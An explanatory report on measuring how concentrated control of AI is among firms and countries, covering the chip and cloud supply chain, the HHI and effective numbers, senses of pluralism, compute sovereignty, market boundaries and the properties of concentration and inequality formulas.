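# Measuring the Concentration of AI Among Firms and States, and the Limits of Pluralism Indices

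## What concentration and pluralism mean in AI

Concentration is the extent to which a few actors hold most of a total, such as chips, customers, investment or votes. Economists developed measures of it for ordinary product markets, and competition authorities use those measures when they review mergers. In AI, the actors may be countries as well as firms, and the total may be something nobody sells, such as the right to decide how a model behaves. Pluralism is loosely the opposite, in which many parties or many views have a place. The word has at least three different meanings, and an AI industry can be pluralistic in one sense but not in another. Before anyone can test a claim such as "a few companies and countries control AI", they need to know which total the speaker has in mind and what harm the speaker expects.

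### How an AI system is made, and who controls each step

An AI system begins with minerals such as gallium, silicon and rare earths, which refiners turn into usable materials. Chip companies, above all Nvidia, design the processors. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the finished chips in data centres, which use large amounts of electricity. Developers train models there on vast collections of text, images and other data. They or their customers then build the models into services such as chatbots, coding assistants and search engines.

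Firms hold most of the control over AI, from chips to services. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, divides this part of the chain into five layers (computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications) and lists the 20 largest AI firms. The seven most valuable are all American, and together they are worth more than twice as much as the other 13 combined. Several of these firms, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, work in most or all of the layers, so a figure for any single layer understates their reach.

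For minerals, further down the supply chain, it is more natural to measure concentration by country. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the whole chain, puts China's share at 79 per cent of cobalt refining, 90 per cent of rare-earth processing and 99 per cent of gallium production. States also influence the layers that firms run. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, but only if Nvidia could get permission to sell them in China.

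### Shares, the HHI and the effective number

An actor's share is its part of the total, usually in per cent. The most common way to boil a list of shares down to one number is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares each percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The squares of these shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an HHI of 3,000. The largest firm has two fifths of the market but contributes more than half of the index, because squaring gives large shares extra weight. A market with only one firm scores 10,000, and a market with very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Some authors write shares as fractions, which gives a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplying their scores by 10,000 makes them comparable.

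In 1969, the economist Morris Adelman proposed a more intuitive way to read the HHI. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same HHI. In the example, the HHI of 3,000 gives an effective number of about 3.3, so the four unequal firms are about as concentrated as 3.3 equal ones.

In Akimitsu's figures, the two ends of the chain are far apart on this scale. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many models, about a dozen providers shared the traffic in July 2026, and the largest had 19 per cent. The HHI was 1,149, an effective number of 8.7, though one platform may be a poor proxy for the market. For gallium production by country, the HHI is 9,804, an effective number of 1.02.

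### Five questions a measurement may serve

People who worry about concentration in AI may have different fears, each of which requires different evidence. They may fear that a few actors can raise prices, that someone can cut off supply, that a small group can dominate politics, that the people affected have no say in decisions, or that AI systems will all give similar answers.

Competition policy has traditionally been concerned with power over prices, since a seller with few rivals can charge more or offer less. The recent record for language models looks fairly benign. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that their quality-adjusted price fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. The brief still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. It also warns that AI agents, which work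 through long tasks on their own, use so much more computation that the cost per task may rise even as unit prices fall. Its assessment of chips and cloud services is gloomier.

The power to cut off supply can be large where power over prices is almost nil, as with gallium. Akimitsu uses a standard result: when an input's price rises by one per cent, the cost of the product rises by one per cent multiplied by that input's share of the total cost. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. If its share were, for illustration, one thousandth, doubling its price would add about a tenth of one per cent to the chip's cost. But a manufacturer who needs gallium and cannot get it cannot make the chip at all, and nearly all of the supply comes from one country. Somebody who studied only prices would miss this risk.

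China has already used this position. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. It suspended the ban in November 2025, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended to 27 January 2027, though sales to American military users remain prohibited. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes a two-month extension of the waivers for China's wider rare-earth controls. Trade figures are a weak guide to China's power to stop gallium exports, because gallium can flow freely during a suspension while that power remains intact.

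Power over political life is harder to tie to any market. One source is wealth: Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who has argued that a dominant firm can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to, since that influence then protects its market position. Other writers describe more abrupt routes. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a small group with a huge AI workforce could seize power over existing institutions or make them obsolete. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses on exclusive access to advanced systems, which could help a small group develop autonomous weapons or take over those a state's military has already deployed. It notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. These arguments are about what could happen, and their probability is a matter of judgement. They matter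 for measurement because market shares would not reveal whether a developer with a tenth of the paying customers was the only holder of the most capable system.

Complaints about exclusion from decisions concern who sets the rules. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) describes "private governance", in which a provider's terms of service and technical choices determine what research a customer may do, which content is acceptable or when an account closes, and the people affected have little ability to negotiate. Marciniak considers the danger greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it decides and have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. Size alone does not create this danger, and even a small supplier of hiring software might meet all four conditions for the applicants it screens.

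Sameness of outputs concerns what AI systems produce, whoever owns them. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected answers to open-ended requests and found an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent between the answers of different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues say they think the published evidence does not establish such a broad conclusion. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, which is easy to beat because answers to the same request are alike partly through sharing a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with clearly different ideas passed the original threshold for convergence in 20 to 32 per cent of cases. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but neither team had a matched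 set of human answers to compare with the models'.

The dispute is partly about how much agreement to expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions the researcher compares. This seems right, and it also applies, though less obviously, to the other four questions, because every concentration figure implies some notion of what an unconcentrated world would look like.

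### Three senses of pluralism

Pluralism of producers exists when many independent actors each hold a real share of AI development. Independence matters because forty-seven developers may all rent computing from the same few cloud providers and buy chips from the same designer. Marciniak observes that a variety of products can coexist with concentrated control of infrastructure. This kind of pluralism most directly affects prices and supply. It also affects political power, provided that the producers have comparable capabilities and do not act together.

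Pluralism of participation exists when the people whom an AI system affects can shape its aims, data, safeguards and use. Mushkani (2025) defines AI pluralism this way in *Measuring What Matters* and bases the AI Pluralism Index, which scores individual producers, on that definition. This kind of pluralism does not depend on the number of producers. A single public laboratory that gave affected people a binding say over its models would have pluralism of participation without pluralism of producers, while forty competing firms that never consulted anyone would have only pluralism of producers.

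Pluralism of outputs exists when AI systems together offer a range of views and answers. Researchers often study the narrower question of how a single model should respond when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model "Overton-pluralistic" if its response covers all the reasonable answers, after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance. A model can also be "steerable", meaning that it takes on a particular perspective on request, or "distributional", meaning that its answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that claims of pluralism need a stated reference group, whether a whole population, a country or a subgroup. A model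 that matches American opinion closely might match Indian opinion badly.

Having more producers does not necessarily make outputs more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models from three companies to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. The team also calculated an effective number of comparisons, using entropy instead of squared shares. It was 6.2 across all the answers, but only 1.9 among those that settled on one metaphor. This is an extreme case, since time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Conversely, a monopolist could offer a model that sets out every reasonable view.

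The word "pluralism" also appears in the names of instruments that have little to do with who develops AI. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Pluralism Monitor* (2026) tests how nine AI systems show, cite and rank news sources in ten countries. Its findings concern plurality in the media and are separate from the AI Pluralism Index's scores.

### Four families of instrument

Share-based measures record how much of a total each actor holds. They include the HHI, the concentration ratio (the combined share of the largest few actors) and the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality among the actors counted). They are appealing because the same arithmetic works for gallium, cloud revenue and model usage, which allowed Akimitsu to put most of the supply chain on one scale.

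Country rankings score each state on its AI capacity or policies. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* reviews nine efforts to track AI, seven of which combine many indicators into a single score, called a composite index. The Global AI Index, produced by the news company Tortoise Media, uses 122 indicators for 83 countries. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries, and its indicators include fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post. Such an index may be a sensible guide to whether a country can use AI, but it does not measure concentration, because all 174 countries could improve their scores in a year when one of them bought most of the world's new chips.

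Producer scorecards grade companies and laboratories on their conduct. Examples are Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers what developers disclose, and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Scorecards can provide evidence about who is excluded from decisions, which shares cannot. But they normally give a very large company and a minor laboratory equal standing, and the AI Pluralism Index leaves out capability and risk by design.

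Maps of power relations record who supplies, funds, owns or regulates whom. They are useful because an actor's position matters as well as its size. A small supplier whom nobody can replace may have more leverage than a large one with rivals. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) notes that the HHI does not capture where an actor sits in a network or which coalitions it could join. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started from 36 model developers, searched public documents from November 2022 onwards, and used a language model to extract the relationships. After filtering, their network has 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

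The ranking in that network depends heavily on the measure used. Google has the most links, ahead of Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Cen and colleagues ranked the larger actors by how far upstream they stand as suppliers, TSMC came first, followed by the chip company Groq and the data-centre company Crusoe. They also computed an HHI for the links between companies and obtained a high effective number, 51. However, the network omits private deals, and each link counts as one relationship in a given month, whether it stands for a pilot project or a multibillion-dollar contract. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting the links by revenue would show more concentration.

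## Deciding who counts as one firm or one country

Calculating shares requires deciding whose shares to count, and this choice can matter more than the formula. Counted by provider, OpenRouter traffic in July 2026 was about as concentrated as if 8.7 equal firms had shared it. Akimitsu also reports that Chinese developers had about 66 per cent of that traffic and American developers about 33 per cent. Squaring and adding those two shares gives an HHI of about 5,450, equivalent to 1.8 equal countries. Somebody worried about prices would probably want the figure by provider, since two Chinese firms can still undercut each other, while the figure by country would suit somebody worried that a government might cut off access.

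### Laboratories, parents and partners

Subsidiaries are easy to classify. Alphabet, Google's parent company, wholly owns Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, so it makes little sense to count the two separately. It is harder to classify a laboratory that has its own management but depends on a large investor for money and computing power.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The investors had obtained equity, rights to some revenue, and certain rights of consultation and control. The laboratories had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff thought these deals could make computing power and engineers harder for other developers to get, make it costly for a laboratory to change its cloud provider,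 and give the investors sensitive information that their rivals lack.

The terms of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies have kept changing. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the new for-profit company. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and according to court documents made public in 2025, Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, without voting rights. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Later funding rounds can dilute any of these stakes, so a calculation that counts partners as one firm should state the date it applies to.

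Whether to count partners as one firm depends on what the figure is for. If the concern is prices, the test is whether the partners still compete for customers. Microsoft and OpenAI both sell AI assistants to businesses, and a minority stake doesn't let Microsoft set OpenAI's prices, though it gives Microsoft a reason to compete less fiercely. Economists have a version of the HHI that adjusts for shared ownership, which avoids an all-or-nothing choice. If the concern is supply, a cloud contract may matter more than a stake, because a laboratory that can't move its work elsewhere depends on its provider's decisions regardless of who owns its shares.

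Counting two actors as one can raise the HHI considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has 25 per cent of the market for AI services, Google 20, Anthropic 20, Microsoft 10 and Amazon 5, and that ten small firms have 2 per cent each. Combining two actors with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by that amount. Counting Microsoft and OpenAI as one firm therefore adds 2 × 10 × 25 = 500 points.

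| Who counts as one firm | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody merged | 1,590 | 6.3 |
| Microsoft + OpenAI | 2,090 | 4.8 |
| Microsoft + OpenAI; Amazon + Anthropic | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Microsoft + OpenAI; Google + Anthropic | 2,890 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft + OpenAI; Amazon + Google + Anthropic | 3,290 | 3.0 |
| All five as one | 6,440 | 1.6 |

US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, so the first merger alone puts this market in that category.

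The lower rows show a problem with merging. Anthropic has two large investors, Amazon and Google, so a rule that merges every investor with its laboratory also merges these two, although they are rivals in cloud services. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic then links all five companies. The resulting effective number of 1.6 seems implausible as a measure of competition between them, though it might reasonably reflect their financial ties. It is probably most informative to publish the figure with nobody merged and the figure with each partnership merged, and to state which rule produced each.

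### Where a data centre stands, who runs it and whose chips it uses

AI computing is also hard to assign to a single country, because a data centre in one country may belong to a company from a second and use chips sold by a company from a third. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three levels: how much AI computing is located in a country, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips.

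The researchers applied this scheme to nine public cloud providers, which rent out computers to any paying customer. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). Together, the nine have about 70 per cent of the world market. At the end of 2024, the researchers used the providers' customer websites to list each "cloud region" (a cluster of connected data centres) and the chips offered there. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models.

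The 132 regions were fairly spread out by location. The United States had 26, just under a fifth, China had 22, and the countries of the European Union had 27 between them. Brazil was the only host country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Nine of the 33 host countries had only chips suited to running finished models, while the other 24 could also support training.

The distribution of the same 132 regions is very different when they are grouped by owner. A New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished in 2025 reports that American companies operated 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. If Europe is counted as a single actor, these shares give an HHI of about 5,240, equivalent to 1.9 equal actors. Hawkins and her colleagues say that the strongest form of sovereignty at this level requires domestic data centres run by domestically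 owned providers. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met that standard.

This result follows partly from the design of the census. All nine providers it covers come from the United States, China or Europe, so it could not have counted a Japanese or Indian cloud company of any size. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningfully to their home markets. The census also leaves out government supercomputers and the clusters that companies such as Meta build for their own use.

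Classified by the vendor's home country, the United States is far ahead, since most of the accelerators came from Nvidia. American and Chinese cloud companies have been investing in their own chips, which could change this ranking. The ranking also depends on whether chips are classified by where they are designed or where they are made, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but Taiwanese factories make the vast majority of them.

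China's position depends on whether regions are counted by location, owner or chip vendor. It had about 17 per cent of the regions by location but about 30 per cent by owner, because 19 of the 39 Chinese-run regions were abroad. The other 20 were in China, so foreign companies must have run about two of the 22 regions there. China looks like one of two great powers by owner, but by chip vendor it looks like a large customer of the United States. All but three of the 19 regions abroad used Nvidia chips, which Chinese companies had been able to buy before American restrictions.

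*Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (Oxford Martin School, 2026) describes an analysis in which the UK hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, explained that foreign cloud companies run most of this infrastructure through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines. If those companies or their governments restricted access, servers in Britain could become unusable.

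The three levels correspond to different threats. The host state can inspect a building, tax it or cut off its electricity. The operator can lock out a customer remotely, perhaps within minutes. The chip vendor's government can stop the next shipment but has much less control over chips already running. Averaging the levels into one sovereignty score would therefore be a mistake, at least without stating which threat the score measures.

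### What the law and the money add

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state normally has jurisdiction over conduct on its territory and can also claim jurisdiction over its own companies when they act abroad. The United States and China have passed laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Several governments may therefore have a claim on the same data centre. Whether a claim gives a government control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states.

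Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total dollar value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the figures were 27 and 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects, which made up 5 per cent of the value, but this is likely to be an underestimate because information on China was scarce. The team used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. The proxy is rough because construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts.

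The missing data matter even more. The team found no operator for 53 per cent of projects, which account for 36 per cent of the value. The American share of value would be 48 per cent if none of those projects had an American operator, and 84 per cent if all of them did. Leaving them out of the total gives 75 per cent. All three figures are consistent with the dataset, so quoting any one of them without mentioning the unknown operators would give a false sense of precision.

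Governments have begun to write these distinctions into policy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, and more sensitive infrastructure must meet stricter requirements for European ownership and location. The American companies Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell "sovereign" products to foreign governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence instead of removing it. A researcher who relied on the label "sovereign" to decide which country controls a data centre would be wrong in some of these cases.

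### Drawing the boundary of the market

The discussion so far has been about the numerator of a market share. The denominator is the size of the whole market, and the market's boundary should depend on what users could switch to.

Competition authorities have a standard test for where a market's boundary lies. They imagine that one company sells everything inside a proposed boundary, and ask whether it would profit from a small but lasting price rise, often 5 per cent. Suppose the company has 100 customers who each pay $100, and that serving each one costs $55. Its profit is $4,500. At a price of $105 it makes $50 per customer, so it earns the same profit if it keeps 90 of them. If more than ten would leave for some product outside the boundary, the boundary is too narrow, so the authority adds that product and runs the test again.

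The test can go wrong when the seller already has a lot of market power. A monopolist raises its price until some customers start looking elsewhere, so a further rise will drive many of them away and make the market seem wider than it is. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case about the chemical company du Pont. The fallacy might well apply to AI accelerators, where one firm supplies about 86 per cent of the market, by Akimitsu's figures.

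An earlier census by the Oxford group shows how much a result can depend on where the boundary is drawn. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed the cloud regions of six American and Chinese providers in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. In 30 of those countries, the providers offered Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of AI accelerator. They call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", countries whose chips are better suited to running models the "Compute South", and countries with no public cloud AI computing the "Compute Desert".

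The published table gives three different HHIs by country, depending on which GPUs count. Of the 101 regions with any GPU, China had 27 and the United States 22, for an HHI of 1,317. Among regions with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, the United States had the most, and the HHI is 1,910. Of the nine regions with the H100, then the most powerful chip, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands, for an HHI of 8,025.

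The right figure depends on the user. A company that wanted to train a large model in 2023 could not sensibly have used the older V100, the most common chip in China's regions, so the broadest figure would have made its options look better than they were. For a company running a small model, the V100 might have been adequate, and the figure of 8,025 would then have greatly overstated the concentration it faced. Narrow boundaries also tend to exaggerate concentration for new products, since almost every product is available in only a few places in its first year. The team excluded Google's own AI chips for practical reasons, although some customers could have switched to them.

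Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted Hong Kong separately from China because its legal system is partly distinct and cloud providers list it on its own. Adding its three GPU regions to China's would raise the broadest HHI from 1,317 to 1,475.

None of these calculations uses the number of chips. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which sets out the same method for governments, says the method's main limitation is that it records which types of chip a region offers but not how many. Cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would provide them. The experts generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more GPUs of any given type than regions elsewhere. If so, a count of regions understates the American share.

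Discussions of cloud computing more often define the market too broadly than too narrowly. Akimitsu argues that the boundaries in his study are already settled because each layer is a single step that users cannot bypass with a substitute. This is convincing for ASML's circuit-printing machines but much less so for the cloud layer, where his HHI of 1,410 covers cloud infrastructure in general, including ordinary storage and web hosting. In the later Oxford census, 93 of the 225 cloud regions had no AI accelerators. A developer who needs accelerators cannot switch to those regions, so their revenue doesn't belong in that developer's market. Akimitsu does label cloud revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity.

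### National and local concentration

Economists have long argued about where to draw boundaries when measuring whether American markets have become more concentrated, a debate Akimitsu summarises. Autor and colleagues (2020) found rising concentration across most sectors since the early 1980s. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021) found that concentration in product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Benkard and colleagues (2026) used narrow product markets like those in antitrust cases and found that the median HHI declined between 1994 and 2019.

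A single expanding chain can raise concentration in a country while lowering it in each town. In a country of ten equal-sized towns, each with two independent shops that split the local trade equally, the HHI is 5,000 in each town. It is 500 nationally, because each of the 20 shops has 5 per cent of sales. Now a chain opens a branch in every town and takes a third of the trade, leaving a third for each independent shop. The HHI in each town falls to 3,333 because shoppers have three choices instead of two, while the national HHI rises to about 1,330 because one company has a third of all sales.

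People buy groceries from shops in their town, so the local figure is the better guide to prices, while the national figure better reflects the chain's influence over suppliers or politicians. The economist Carl Shapiro argues more generally that a national figure may not correspond to any market in which buyers choose. He also points out that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers, so judging a rise requires knowing its cause.

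When Amazon or Google opens a cloud region in a country with a single local provider, customers there gain an option even as global concentration rises. How much local concentration matters depends on how well a distant data centre can substitute for a nearby one. Distance is often tolerable for training a model but more of a problem for a service that has to respond instantly, and laws about where data may go can rule out foreign regions altogether. The computing market open to the Kenyan start-up Qhala extends beyond Kenya, but distant data centres are a poor substitute for local ones. The company rents computing outside Africa to build a language model for African languages, and its staff cram their work into the morning, while most American programmers are asleep, to get faster connections.

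### What a published figure should state

A reader can check a concentration figure only if its publisher gives the following details:

- The total and the date: for example, AI cloud regions at the end of 2024, or dollars of planned investment.
- The rule for firms: whether subsidiaries count with their parents, which partnerships count as one actor, and what the figure would be without those mergers.
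- The rule for countries: whether nationality means the location of the data centre, the home of its operator or the home of the chip vendor, and how the publisher treats the EU and Hong Kong.
- The boundary: which products and places are inside it, and why users could not easily switch to those outside.
- The weighting: whether a small site counts as much as a huge one.
- The gaps: which providers the data leave out by design, how much of the total has no identified holder, and how far the result would move if all of that belonged to the largest actor.

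## Choosing a formula, and what each one hides

Once a researcher has decided who counts as one actor and where the market ends, different formulas can lead to very different conclusions about the same list of shares. Du Pisanie (2013), in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, compared many of these formulas on a market of five firms with shares of 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. This market, which is also the example used below, has an HHI of 2,650, which gives an effective number of 3.8 firms.

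### What a measure should do

Economists have tried to narrow the choice by listing the properties that any measure of concentration should have. Hall and Tideman (1967), in *Measures of Concentration*, drew up one list. Hannah and Kay drew up another in 1977, which du Pisanie restates as four tests:

- Rank the firms from largest to smallest and keep a running total of their shares. If one market's running total is above another's at every step until both reach 100 per cent, the first market should score as more concentrated.
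- If customers move from a smaller firm to a larger one, the measure should rise.
- If a firm of below-average size enters and the others shrink in proportion, it should fall.
- If two firms merge, it should rise.

The ranking test leaves some pairs of markets undecided. Estache, Katte and Kieffer (2022) give the example of an HHI of 2,500, which can come from four equal firms or from one firm with about 49 per cent and many small rivals. The largest firm has a greater share in the second market (49 per cent against 25), but the three largest firms together have a smaller one (about 53 per cent against 75). Which market is more concentrated depends on whether one worries about a dominant firm or about a lack of alternatives, and no list of properties can settle that.

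Hall and Tideman also wanted replication, meaning that measured concentration should halve if every firm splits into two equal firms. The HHI has this property, because two halves of a share s contribute 2 × (s/2)² = s²/2. Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, objects that no real market behaves this way and that nobody has rigorously justified the requirement. The objection has some force when the index is reported on its own. But converting the index to a count such as "3.8 equal firms" requires replication, since pooling two equal-sized countries, each with its own 3.8 effective firms, should give 7.6.

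### The concentration ratio and the HHI

In the example, the concentration ratio is 85 per cent for the top three firms and 95 per cent for the top four. The ratio is easy to explain and requires only the leaders' sales and the market total.

The concentration ratio hides how the leading firms divide their combined share. A four-firm ratio of 80 per cent can go with an HHI of about 1,600, if the four are equal and everyone else is tiny, or nearly 6,400, if one firm has almost all of the 80. A merger between the firms with 10 and 5 per cent leaves the three-firm ratio at 85. Hannah and Kay were fairly forgiving about this, since the ratio may fail to move but never moves the wrong way. Hall and Tideman found that in practice it gave results fairly similar to the HHI's. That finding is less reassuring for AI hardware, where some markets have three suppliers or fewer, and so have a four-firm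 ratio of 100 per cent however the suppliers divide the sales.

The HHI passes all four of Hannah and Kay's tests and can be read as a probability. An HHI of 2,650 means there is a 26.5 per cent chance that two randomly chosen units of the total belong to the same firm. Even a large entrant usually lowers the HHI. In the five-firm market, a newcomer would need a share of more than about 42 per cent to raise it.

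Kvålseth argues that the HHI is too sensitive in concentrated markets and not sensitive enough in others. Moving d percentage points from a firm with share b to a larger one with share a raises the HHI by 2d(a − b + d). Moving five points from a firm with 20 per cent to one with 30 per cent therefore raises it by 150, while moving five points from a firm with 5 per cent to one with 70 per cent raises it by 700. Kvålseth would prefer an index that responds evenly. For ten firms, the HHI is 1,000 if their shares are equal and 10,000 if one firm has the whole market. If each firm's share is halfway between those two cases, one firm has 55 per cent and the other nine have 5 per cent each. Kvålseth thinks the index should then be halfway too, at 5,500, but the HHI is only 3,250.

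Of the nineteen earlier formulas that Kvålseth reviewed, only three meet this requirement, and each of those lacks some other property. Kvålseth also proves that no index can meet both this requirement and replication, so a researcher has to choose what equal steps on the scale should mean. The effective number removes some of the unevenness. In the five-point transfer example, with four firms in each market, it falls by almost the same amount in both cases, from 3.85 to 3.64 and from 1.90 to 1.68.

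### Entropy and the family of effective numbers

Shannon entropy comes from information theory, where it measures how uncertain one is about the outcome of a random draw. Here the draw is a unit of the total and the outcome is its holder. With shares written as fractions p, the formula is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy falls as concentration rises. It is 1.43 for the five firms, which means little to most readers. Raising e to that power gives an effective number of 4.18, the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same entropy.

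This is higher than the 3.77 obtained from the HHI because entropy gives small firms more weight. Both belong to one family, which Hannah and Kay used in economics and ecologists call Hill numbers:

D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q sets how much weight the formula gives to large shares. At q = 0, the formula gives the number of firms. As q approaches 1, it gives the entropy version, at q = 2 it gives the HHI version, and as q grows without limit it approaches one divided by the largest share. For the five firms, these values are 5, 4.18, 3.77 and 2.86.

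Publishing scores at several orders helps distinguish markets that look the same at one order. Four equal firms score 4 at every order. A market where one firm holds 49 per cent and 26 equal rivals split the rest also scores 4.0 at q = 2, but it scores 27 at q = 0, 10.5 at q = 1 and 2.0 at q = ∞. High orders are more useful to somebody who fears that one company might cut off supply, and low orders to somebody who cares whether small laboratories have a place.

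Another advantage of entropy is that it splits neatly into levels. Suppose the firms with 35 and 20 per cent are in one country and the other three are in another. The countries' shares are then 55 and 45 per cent, which gives an effective number of 1.99 countries. The average entropy within the countries, weighted by their shares, corresponds to 2.10 firms. Multiplying the two gives 4.18, the figure for the whole market. The HHI has no such simple split. Marfels (1971) judged entropy the best of the measures he discussed because of its axiomatic foundation, though he thought antitrust authorities might prefer something simpler. Entropy's drawback is that it needs good data on small firms, which are usually the hardest data to find.

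### Gini and Theil

The Gini coefficient and the Theil index measure inequality among the firms counted. With N firms ranked from largest to smallest, the Gini coefficient is:

G = 1 − (1 × p₁ + 3 × p₂ + 5 × p₃ + … + (2N − 1) × pₙ) / N

For the five firms, the sum in brackets is 3.4, so G = 1 − 3.4/5 = 0.32. The Theil index is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy, T = ln N − H, which here is 1.61 − 1.43 = 0.18. Both indices are zero when all firms have equal shares, whether there are five firms or five hundred. They are also zero for a monopoly, because there are no other firms to compare it with.

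Two changes to the market show why this matters. In the first, the firms with 10 and 5 per cent merge. In the second, a hundred firms enter with 0.01 per cent each, and the original five firms' combined share falls to 99 per cent, with their relative sizes unchanged.

| Measure | Five firms | Two smallest merge | 100 tiny entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-three share | 85% | 85% | 84.2% |
| HHI | 2,650 | 2,750 | 2,597 |
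| Effective number (HHI) | 3.77 | 3.64 | 3.85 |
| Effective number (entropy) | 4.18 | 3.80 | 4.56 |
| Gini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Theil | 0.18 | 0.05 | 3.14 |

The Gini and Theil figures move in the wrong direction in both cases. Both fall after the merger, even though it removes a competitor, because the remaining four firms are closer in size. The entrants give customers slightly more choice, but the Gini coefficient triples because fewer than 5 per cent of the firms now have 99 per cent of the market. The HHI barely changes when they enter, which seems right because they have won only 1 per cent of sales between them.

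Du Pisanie concludes that economists should use neither concentration ratios nor inequality measures to measure seller concentration. The case against the Gini coefficient is, if anything, stronger than he makes it. He reports that the coefficient correctly falls when six firms with 1 per cent of the market each join the original five, but by his own formula it rises from 0.32 to about 0.62. Adelman explained the difference between inequality and concentration in 1951, but Hannah and Kay complained in 1977 that economists kept confusing the two.

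Inequality can still be worth measuring for its own sake. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, use both measures to study downloads of open AI models, on the grounds that the HHI emphasises the leaders while the Gini coefficient covers all participants equally. The choice of participants can matter, however. Their sample leaves out more than half of the 1.88 million models on the platform, though those models account for only 2.4 per cent of downloads. Including them would lower the HHI by about 5 per cent, but the effect on the Gini coefficient would depend on how their downloads are distributed.

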